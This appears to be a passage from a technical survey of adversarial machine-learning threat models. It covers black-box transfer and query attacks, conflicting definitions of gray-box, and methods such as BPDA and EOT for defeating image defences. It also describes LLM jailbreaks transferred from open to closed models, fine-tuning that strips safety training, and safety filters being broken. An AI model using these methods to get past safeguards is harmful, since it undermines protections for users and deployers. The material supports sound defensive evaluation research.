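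Papernot and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), used queries to train the surrogate. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, queries the target for their labels and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker then creates new inputs by shifting the existing ones in the directions where the surrogate's gradients show its output changes fastest, queries the target for their labels, and retrains. After several rounds, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. With 800 training queries, this achieved success rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

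Each round doubles the training set, so n starting inputs and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries. With 100 inputs and six rounds, that is 6,400. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the same group doubled the set for only the first σ rounds and then added a fixed number of inputs, κ, per round, which requires n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the six rounds take 2,000 queries. The attacker makes these queries only once, whereas the query attacks above need new queries for each image.

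Attacking through a substitute model works less well on harder tasks. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a substitute for a CIFAR-10 network, FGSM examples built on it fooled the target in 76.1% of untargeted attempts and 11.48% of targeted ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is stronger in a white-box setting, succeeded in only 25.3% and 5.3%. FGSM probably transferred better because it made much larger changes to the images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues considered the approach impractical for ImageNet, where the substitute would need far more capacity and training data.

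Attackers can often download suitable surrogates instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that untargeted examples transferred easily between large ImageNet networks, but targeted ones almost never kept their intended label. They had more success when they optimised each example against an ensemble of surrogates, since an example that fools several networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one. Attackers have since used ensembles to transfer jailbreaks from open-weight to closed language models.

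Reported transfer rates can include results on networks whose weights the attacker had. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% for an ensemble attack and compares this to white-box performance. The averages in its results table cover seven networks, but four of them belonged to the ensemble, so the attacker had their weights. One attack in that table averages 94.8% over all seven networks and 89.3% over the three outside the ensemble.

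*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also argues that the common protocol, untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, overestimates transfer because it allows large changes and counts any wrong label as a success. It adds targeted tests at 16/255 and 4/255, and describes the smaller budget as an overly strict stress test. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers, sorted transfer attacks into six categories and concluded that the lack of a standard evaluation had led to biased comparisons.

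It is also unclear which surrogate an attacker should choose. *Defense That Attacks* holds that networks trained to resist attacks make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such pattern among defended networks. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each pick as a surrogate for nine attacks on the other defended networks. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. It also compared defended networks only with each other, so both findings could be correct.

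Many newer attacks combine transfer with queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several, including CGAttack. This attack learns a distribution of adversarial examples from surrogate models, then keeps part of it fixed and adjusts the rest using the target model's outputs.

### How much "black-box" covers

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four assumptions about the attacker:

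- **Interaction:** whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input.
- **Feedback:** whether each query returns only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them.
- **Quality of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker's own data overlaps fully, partly or not at all with the kind of data the target was trained on.
- **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker has enough of it to train a useful model.

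They treat a downloaded model as a separate resource, because it gives the attacker the benefit of its training data without the data itself.

These assumptions produce a grid of 24 black-box cells, half of which are empty. Some of the neglected cells describe realistic attackers. Commercial APIs often return scores for a few top labels, yet only one attack in the review was designed for that kind of feedback. An attacker can also easily collect many loosely related images from the internet, but no attack in the review assumes plentiful data with partial or no overlap.

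Suya and colleagues then ran their own experiments, which overturned some published comparisons. For example, ODS-RGF combines queries with four surrogate models, and its designers had shown that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way, by trying a transfer attack first and using Square Attack only on the images where that failed.

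| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The original comparison had credited the new algorithm with an advantage that came at least partly from the surrogates.

Suya and colleagues tested transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet images and found that the results depended heavily on the stopping rule. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of iterations, although one attack's iterations can take twice as long as another's. When every attack instead ran for 30 minutes per batch of images, some rankings reversed. The success rate of one targeted attack rose from below 20% to nearly 80% with enough iterations. An attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because the examples fool the surrogates almost at once, while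 success on the target may keep rising for a long time. Against one adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten iterations.

Runtime also matters for query attacks. Among label-only attacks, one based on Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often than RayS when few queries were allowed, but RayS did much better given the same computing time. An attacker worried about API charges, or about defences that look for suspicious sequences of queries, may prefer the Bayesian attack. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a query attack that covers small parts of an image, compares methods on success, number of queries and runtime.

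Easy tests hide differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues report that in an untargeted test, Square Attack's first query, which is random noise added without any feedback, changed the predicted label of about 35% of images. They recommend also testing with targeted attacks, smaller budgets and adversarially trained targets, where the gaps between attacks are wider.

A claim that a model resists black-box attacks means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can make, what feedback the model returns, and what data and surrogate models the attacker has. Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost every time.

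### The nesting argument

Anyone with a model's weights can run the model and answer their own queries. A white-box attacker can therefore carry out any black-box attack on a private copy and use whatever it finds against the target. If B is the set of attacks open to a black-box attacker and W is the set open to a white-box attacker, then B is contained in W, and

(best success rate in W) ≥ (best success rate in B)

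This holds if both attackers have the same goal, perturbation budget, computing power and auxiliary data, and face the same system. It may fail if the black-box attacker can query a whole product, including its filters, while the white-box attacker has only the weights of the model inside it.

The inequality compares the best possible attacks, which are unknown for most networks. A paper reports only the attacks its authors ran, and among those a black-box attack can be stronger than a white-box one. The next table shows the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured under each part of AutoAttack for three networks, designed by Carmon et al., Mądry et al. and Xiao et al. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. Lower figures mean stronger attacks, and only Square Attack is black-box.

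| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit-based | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, every white-box attack beats Square Attack. On the other two, Square Attack beats every white-box attack, and on the third FAB finds no adversarial examples. Square Attack also beat every white-box attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks in the study and tied on the ninth. These results don't contradict the inequality, because a white-box attacker could have run Square Attack too. But the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples, which is a good reason to include a black-box attack in a white-box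 test. White-box results can also be misleading for networks trained on FGSM examples. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that these networks appear more robust to white-box than to black-box attacks, because training has made their gradients a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

He et al. tested only white-box attacks, arguing that these give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. The best possible white-box attack would give that bound, but the success rate of the five attacks they ran is only a lower bound.

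The same argument applies to some black-box attackers. Someone who sees scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the best attack with scores is at least as strong as the best one without them. Published attacks don't always follow this order either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks in which each query returns the top label and its score. The adapted version clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label.

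Other black-box attackers can't be ranked this way. One may have four good surrogates and no access to the target, while another has 10,000 queries and no surrogates. Neither can run all of the other's attacks, so which is more dangerous depends on the target and how closely the surrogates resemble it.

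## Gray-box attacks and labels that change meaning between papers

The gray-box label is rare among the attack algorithms in Machado and colleagues' survey but more common in papers that propose defences. A defended system has at least two parts, a classifier and something that protects it, and an attacker may know one better than the other. Most definitions of gray-box describe such an attacker, but they vary in how much the attacker knows about the defence, from nothing to almost everything.

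### Competing definitions

Under the most common definition, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested defences that transform an image before it reaches the classifier, for example by JPEG compression. Their gray-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know the defence strategy. Researchers simulate this attacker by running a white-box attack on the unprotected classifier and feeding the resulting images to the defended system.

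*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020), *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) and *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) use much the same definition. All three propose add-on defences that leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so it is easy to imagine an attacker who has the classifier but not the add-on. Liu, Yi and colleagues concentrate on this attacker because confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to learn everything about a commercial model and its defences. But the same secrecy would usually also hide the classifier's weights, which their gray-box attacker has.

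Gray-box and black-box tests can also differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. In the main gray-box test of Guo and colleagues, the defender transforms each image and passes it to the same network that the attacker used to craft the attack. In the black-box test, the defender uses a network trained on transformed images, and the attacker lacks its weights. The best defence stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training, which helps the network classify transformed images whether or not anyone has attacked them. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), which also defines gray-box this way, uses one network for its gray-box and black-box tests and a different one for its white-box test, so its white-box results differ from the others in both the attacker's knowledge and the network.

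Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, had proposed a different gray-box attacker six months before Guo and colleagues' paper appeared. Their defence uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to copy their input, to reject images that look unlike normal data and to repair the rest. Every attacker in the paper knows the classifier completely, so the labels describe only what the attacker knows about the defence:

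- A white-box attacker knows the defence's parameters.
- A black-box attacker does not know them.
- A gray-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters, including its structure, training data and training settings.

On this wording the gray-box attacker is also a black-box attacker, since neither knows the parameters.

Meng and Chen wanted this middle category because they thought white-box attacks would be very hard to stop. They took the idea from cryptography, where a cipher's design can be public as long as the key is secret. MagNet trains many autoencoders and picks one at random when it runs, so an attacker who can't predict the choice must fool all of them. On images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, this raised accuracy from 0% in the white-box case to 80% in the gray-box case.

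Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported an attack that bypassed MagNet more than 99% of the time. The attacker trains their own copy of the defence, builds adversarial examples against the copy and uses them on the original. The attacker must know the defence's design but not its parameters, so the attack is gray-box in Meng and Chen's sense. It would not be for Guo and colleagues, whose gray-box attacker doesn't know what the defence is.

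Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) use both meanings of gray-box in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*. In their threat model, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and the defence method, but not the defence's parameters. The defence adds a second output to the network and flags any input for which the two outputs don't form an expected pair. But when they explain why this catches gray-box attacks, they assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence exists and so changes only the first output. This attacker is weaker than the one in their threat model. They later discuss an attacker who knows about both outputs, and call this gray-box too.

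*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests detectors against three attackers, which it defines without colour labels, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Meng and Chen's gray-box attacker is similar but knows the training data. Carlini and Wagner also call the limited-knowledge attack black-box, even though the attacker has the classifier whenever the detector is a separate model.

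Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. Their gray-box attacker knows the defence is there and can run images through it, but can't compute gradients through it. This is a strong position because the attacker can train a second network to imitate the defence and use the imitation's gradients. An attack of this kind and PGD with the defence's true gradients were the two most effective in their tests. Räber and colleagues credit their three levels of attacker knowledge to Carlini and Wagner, but Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker can't run the trained detector.

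The broadest definition of gray-box comes from a review of 183 backdoor defences, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which uses the term for everything that is neither white-box nor black-box. White-box means full access to the architecture, weights, training process and training data. Black-box means that a defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and that an attacker can influence the model only indirectly. The labels apply to both attackers and defenders, and describe what each can do as well as what each knows. A single incident can therefore have two labels. If an attacker trains a model with a backdoor and publishes it, the attacker is white-box because they had full access, while someone who downloads the model is gray-box because they have its weights but not its training data.

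The next table compares these definitions. Its last column shows how each source would label an attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the defence.

| Source | What the gray-box attacker knows about the defence | Label for an attacker with the classifier but no knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Vacanti and Van Looveren, Liu, Yi and colleagues, *Countering Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Gray-box |
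| Meng and Chen | Everything except its parameters | Black-box |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | The method but not the parameters; in one passage, nothing | Gray-box in that passage |
| Carlini and Wagner | No gray-box level | Zero-knowledge |
| Räber and colleagues | That it exists, and its output for any input | Black-box |
| Abad, Krček and colleagues | Not specified | White-box with full access to the training data and process, otherwise gray-box |

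### One attacker, two labels

Suppose an attacker downloads a standard ImageNet classifier, runs PGD on it and sends the resulting images to a service. The service compresses every image with JPEG before classifying it with the same network, and the attacker doesn't know this. Guo and colleagues would call the attack gray-box, and Räber and colleagues would call it black-box, although both papers test JPEG compression as a defence for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet.

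Each label makes sense, depending on what counts as the target. If the target is the classifier, the attacker knows it completely and lacks only knowledge of the add-on. If the target is the whole service, the attacker has never seen it and uses the bare classifier as a surrogate, which makes this a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues call the attack gray-box but add that it can also be considered a transfer-based black-box attack.

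The "classifier but not the defence" definition also requires a defence that is separate from the classifier. Robust training puts the defence in the weights, so an attacker who has the weights also has the defence, even without knowing how the developer trained the network. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they compared purification with robust training. Their gray-box results table includes adversarially trained networks, but the figures for those networks come from transfer attacks.

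Readers who mistake one meaning of gray-box for another can badly misjudge a defence. Zhang and colleagues compare purifiers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They list an earlier purifier by Yang et al. with a robust accuracy of 82.5% when the attacker uses only the bare classifier and 40.8% when the attack takes the purifier into account. For Purify++ itself the figures are 90.08% and 83.33%, the second from a sample of 512 images. A reader who applied Räber and colleagues' definition to "82.5% against gray-box attacks" would expect the purifier to withstand an attacker who can run it at will, though the test included no such attacker.

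### Knowledge as a set of assets

It is more precise to list what the attacker has. For an attack on a defended classifier, the list could include six assets:

- **Architecture:** the layout of the network, which tells the attacker what kind of surrogate to build.
- **Weights:** the trained parameters, which give exact gradients when combined with the architecture.
- **Training data:** the examples used to train the network, with which the attacker can train a close surrogate.
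- **Preprocessing:** routine steps such as cropping and resizing.
- **Defence:** any detector, purifier or other protection.
- **Randomness:** the random choices that the system makes at run time, such as which of MagNet's autoencoders it uses.

If the attacker either has or lacks each of the six assets, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. In the strictest sense, white-box means the attacker has all six and black-box means the attacker has none. The other 62 combinations would all be gray-box under a definition like that of Abad, Krček and colleagues.

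Some pairs of these attackers can be ranked because, by the nesting argument, an attacker who has everything another has and more is at least as strong. In such a pair, each of the six assets belongs to both attackers, to neither, or only to the one with more assets, which gives 3⁶ = 729 cases. In 64 of these, the two attackers have the same assets, which leaves 665 ranked pairs. There are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs in total, so this rule ranks 33% of them. In the other 67%, each attacker has something the other lacks.

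Some of the 64 combinations are unrealistic, but removing them still leaves most pairs unranked. Weights are of little use without the architecture, and if we assume that an attacker who has the weights also knows the architecture, 48 combinations remain and the rule ranks 39% of the pairs. If we also assume that an attacker who knows the system's random choices knows the defence, 36 combinations remain and the rule ranks 46%. Adding more names between white and black wouldn't help, because no single scale can order two attackers when each has an asset the other lacks.

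The black-box attacker defined by Wang, Li and colleagues lacks the model's weights but has the defender's training data. The gray-box attacker defined by Guo and colleagues has the weights, but the definition doesn't mention the training data. If that attacker doesn't have the data, each attacker has something the other lacks, although the labels suggest that the gray-box attacker is stronger.

Queries, which are not among the six assets, can make a black-box attack more effective than a gray-box one. A black-box attacker who queries a protected system learns something about the defence from every answer, while a gray-box attacker who works only on the bare classifier learns nothing about it. Zhang and colleagues report figures for DiffPure, an older purifier, that fit this explanation. Its robust accuracy was 85.42% against Square Attack, a black-box query attack, and 89.58% against AutoAttack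 examples transferred from the bare classifier. The first figure comes from a subset of the test images, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Vacanti and Van Looveren point out that security against white-box attacks implies security against gray-box and black-box attacks. Security against gray-box attacks, however, doesn't imply security against black-box attacks.

A yes-or-no list still simplifies, because an attacker can have part of an asset. An attacker may know that a defence exists, know its design, be able to run it, or have its parameters, and definitions of gray-box differ in how much of this they grant. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker has training data similar in size and quality to the defender's, but not the same data. If a system makes random choices, the attacker may know the possible choices but not which one the system will make.

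The boundaries between assets aren't always clear either. Many image systems routinely crop and resize their inputs. Guo and colleagues used the same operations as a defence, averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each image. With this defence, the network correctly classified 40% to 60% of images under attacks that nearly always succeeded on the unprotected network, compared with at most 76% without an attack. Knowledge of the cropping could count as knowledge of either the preprocessing or the defence.

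In their review of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues record separately whether the defender knows the architecture, training settings and weights, has clean or poisoned data, and can retrain the model or alter its inputs. They don't rely on the three labels, so readers can compare the assumptions behind two defences even if both papers use the term "gray-box".

### Attack labels in *Safety at Scale*

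Surveys add to the confusion because they have to assign one label to attacks from papers that define it differently. In its chapter on language models, *Safety at Scale* clearly defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one with limited or no knowledge of the parameters who interacts with the model only through API queries. Several of the survey's labels don't fit these definitions, and others depend on details that the definitions leave open. The table gives a selection, which is too small to estimate an error rate for all 574 papers.

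| Attack | Label in the survey | Access that the attack uses | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT-Attack | White-box | The target's output scores | Error |
| Bad Characters | White-box | The target's outputs | Error |
| Typographic attacks | White-box in one chapter, black-box in another | None needed | Error in the first chapter |
| Gradient-based prompt injection (Liu et al., 2024) | Black-box | Gradients from an open-weight model | Follows the chapter's scope, not the definition |
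| GCG | White-box | Gradients from open-weight models, then transfer to closed ones | Ambiguous |
| Fine-tuning attack of Qi et al. | White-box | Fine-tuning | Ambiguous |
| P-DoS | Black-box | Fine-tuning | Ambiguous |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Black-box | The image encoder | Ambiguous |
| InstructTA | Gray-box | The image encoder | Ambiguous |

#### Errors

TextFooler and BERT-Attack change a text classifier's answer by replacing words with others of similar meaning. To find the words that matter most, they remove or mask each word in turn and see how the classifier's scores change. They need no gradients or weights, and both original papers describe the setting as black-box. The survey notes that other word-level attacks, such as GBDA, use gradients to choose substitutions, but it gives both kinds the same label.

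Bad Characters, which uses misleading or invisible characters, has the same problem. Its targets in the survey's table include the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and whose model outsiders can't download.

The chapter's structure probably caused these errors. It divides white-box attacks into character-level and word-level attacks, and black-box attacks into in-context attacks, induced attacks, attacks assisted by a language model, and attacks on tables. A black-box attack that replaces words doesn't fit naturally into any of the black-box categories. The chapter also says that black-box attacks typically manipulate prompts rather than alter the core text. This suggests that the survey sorted these attacks partly by what they change and assigned the knowledge labels accordingly.

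The same thing seems to have happened with typographic attacks, in which a written word in an image leads a model to misread what the image shows. An attacker doesn't need the model's weights to do this. But the chapter on models such as CLIP divides white-box attacks into invisible and visible, and black-box attacks into those made for one sample and universal ones, so a visible attack can only go under white-box. The chapter on vision-language models uses different categories and labels typographic attacks black-box.

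#### Labels that follow from the chapter's scope

Liu et al.'s prompt injection attack uses gradients, and its only target in the survey's table is LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model. JudgeDeceiver, which manipulates language models that judge other models' answers, also uses gradients, and all four of its listed targets have open weights. The survey defines an attack that computes gradients on the target as white-box.

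The survey labels both attacks black-box because the chapter covers only models offered as a service. The label may describe how someone would use the method in practice, building an injection on an open-weight model and then trying it on a closed one. But the table lists only open-weight targets for these attacks, so it doesn't show that either works on a closed model. A reader who filtered the table for black-box attacks would find these two alongside handwritten attacks tested on GPT-4.

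#### Ambiguous cases

*Safety at Scale* labels GCG, a jailbreak method that optimises text using gradients, as white-box, even though its listed targets include the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 as well as Vicuna and LLaMA-2. GCG's designers computed gradients on open-weight models and transferred the resulting jailbreaks to the closed ones, so the attack is white-box against the first group and black-box against the second. The survey's chapter on vision transformers, by contrast, labels attacks built on fully accessible surrogates as black-box. Elsewhere, the survey resolves such a case simply by giving both labels to No-Skim, an attack that makes language models use more computation.

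Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Qi et al. weakened a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten harmful examples. In P-DoS, a single poisoned training sample makes a model produce excessively long outputs. In both attacks, the attacker supplies training data and training changes the weights, but the survey labels the first white-box and the second black-box. It stresses that fine-tuning alters the weights directly when discussing Qi et al., and that the attack works with limited access, such as a fine-tuning API, when discussing P-DoS.

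The labels look even stranger given the listed targets. The survey's table includes GPT-3.5-Turbo under the white-box attack, although customers could fine-tune that model only through an API, without seeing its weights. For the black-box attack, it lists only open-weight models. Neither label is simply wrong, because white-box and black-box describe an attacker's knowledge and don't cover abilities such as fine-tuning. An attacker can change a model's weights through an API without learning any of them.

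Jailbreak in Pieces and InstructTA both target models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model, and developers often take it from a public model such as CLIP. In both attacks, the attacker has the encoder's weights but not the language model's, and optimises an image against the encoder. The survey labels Jailbreak in Pieces black-box and InstructTA gray-box. Gray-box is more informative, since the attacker has part of the system and can compute gradients through it. But the disagreement resembles the one over defended classifiers. An attacker who treats the public encoder as a surrogate for the whole model can reasonably call the attack black-box.

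#### The same labels for defences

In the agent tables of *Safety at Scale*, a defence's label describes the access the defender needs. The language-model chapter labels defences less consistently. It describes rephrasing the input as a white-box defence against prompt injection and cites SPML, a method for writing system prompts in a formal language so that software can check user inputs against them. But the table lists SPML's targets as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people who build on those models don't have their weights. In another section, the survey says it covers jailbreak defences for black-box language models, but it includes LEGILIMENS, which uses a model's internal states.

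A "white-box defence" could therefore be one that needs the model's weights or one that withstands attackers who have them. These properties are independent. A purifier placed in front of a model may not need the model's weights, and may still fail against an attacker who has both the purifier and the model. Meng and Chen use "black box" in two ways in one paper. They say that MagNet treats the classifier as a black box because it reads only the final layer's output, but their black-box attacker knows every weight of that classifier.

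## Whether the attacker knows the defence

The gray-box definitions above disagree mainly about an attacker who has a classifier's weights but may not know its defence, because they use one scale for both knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence.

### Static and adaptive attackers

Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, a paper on detecting adversarial images, keep the two questions apart. They describe two white-box attackers, both with complete knowledge of the network. The static attacker is unaware of any detector and runs existing attacks unchanged. The adaptive attacker knows the detector, including its internal parameters, and tailors the attack to get past it. The same distinction applies to attackers who don't have the weights:

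| | Does not know the defence (static) | Knows the defence (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model's weights | Runs PGD on the bare classifier | Runs PGD on the classifier and defence together |
| Does not have the weights | Runs a standard transfer or query attack | Redesigns a transfer or query attack to suit the defence |

The labels white-box and black-box distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. A survey that lists attacks and defences separately cannot show the columns, because "adaptive" describes an attack in relation to the defence it faces. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), itself a survey, notes that adaptive attacks generally use the same tools as other attacks but aim to circumvent a particular defence. A table of attacks therefore lists PGD once, as white-box, whether the attacker runs it on an undefended classifier or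 has rewritten its loss to fool a detector as well.

An attack can also be adaptive against one defence and static against the next. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers often test a new defence with an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier one, without changing it to suit the new target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it, which excludes these reused attacks. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker must take the new version into account.

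### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning in their 2019 evaluation guidelines. They say that a threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They add that nobody can reasonably expect to keep the algorithm secret, even from a black-box attacker, who may well have read the paper describing it.

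The principle still allows some secrets, such as a cipher's key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for them: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows the original output can subtract it from the observed one to recover the vector. The design of a defence usually fails the first, because replacing it means developing and testing a new one.

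It also makes sense to assume an informed attacker even if the defence's details never leak, because a robust defence has to withstand every attack that the threat model allows, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Static tests cover only attacks written with other defences in mind. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors to show that some detectors failed even against a weak opponent. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing the study to justify such tests.

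Some real attackers don't know the defence. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum, for example, has probably not studied the filter meant to block it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke every filter they tested, but they still call filters useful, within limits, because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Athalye and colleagues also say that one image defence they broke may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about how it works. These concessions support a narrow claim, such as "this filter stops most of the jailbreaks now in circulation", but not the claim that the filter is robust.

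### Obfuscated gradients

A defence can do well in a white-box test simply by breaking the attacker's gradients. Athalye and colleagues call gradients obfuscated when the design of a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still exist, but attacks such as PGD can't find them. This happens in three ways:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression.
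- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, because the defence involves a very long computation.

#### A stand-in for a non-differentiable defence

Suppose a defence g transforms the image and a classifier f labels the result, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). Backpropagation has to pass through both parts. If g rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the input usually leaves its output the same, so the slope is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

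1. Choose a smooth function that behaves much like g. If g leaves the image looking about the same, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is often good enough.
2. Run the image through the real defence and the classifier, and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier as usual, and then through the smooth function in place of g.
4. Change the image in the direction this gives, and repeat.

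With the identity function as the stand-in, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25, so 0.39 becomes 0.50. The true slope is zero, but the attacker uses the classifier's slope at 0.50 instead. If this shows that a lower value would raise the loss, the attacker lowers the pixel by the full budget of 8/255, to about 0.36. The defence rounds this to 0.25, so a change of about 0.03 in the pixel changes the classifier's input by 0.25.

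Each iteration is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker must still use the real defence in step 2. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

#### Averaging over a random defence

If the defence transforms each image at random, a single gradient shows how to beat one transformation, and the system will probably use a different one next time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average:

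1. Draw n random transformations t₁, …, tₙ from the distribution that the defence uses.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Average the n gradients.
4. Change the image in that direction, draw new transformations, and repeat.

In symbols,

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

The attacker needs to know the distribution of transformations but not which one the system will apply, so the method works even if the defender's random numbers stay secret.

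A defence by Xie et al. resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Xie et al. dismissed an attack over a larger set of patterns as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the average gradient from only a sample of the patterns. Athalye et al. used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

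An attacker can combine the two remedies against a defence that is both random and non-differentiable. When a defence makes gradients vanish or explode, Athalye and colleagues write the image as a function of another variable. They choose the function so that the defence leaves the image unchanged, which lets the attacker skip the defence's long computation.

#### Nine defences from one conference

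Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks on these kept to the threat model in each paper. They defeated six completely, reducing accuracy to 0% for four and to 5% and 9% for the other two. They partially defeated the seventh, which kept an accuracy of 55%.

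The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training, and no attack in the study lowered their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

#### When a black-box attack does better

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the white-box test was too weak. Obfuscated gradients are a likely reason.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. But examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning. BPDA later reduced it to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

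The network by Xiao et al. in the AutoAttack results above shows the same sign, since Square Attack beat every white-box attack on it. Each of its layers keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the output can change abruptly and its gradients are of little use. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a deliberate attempt to mask gradients.

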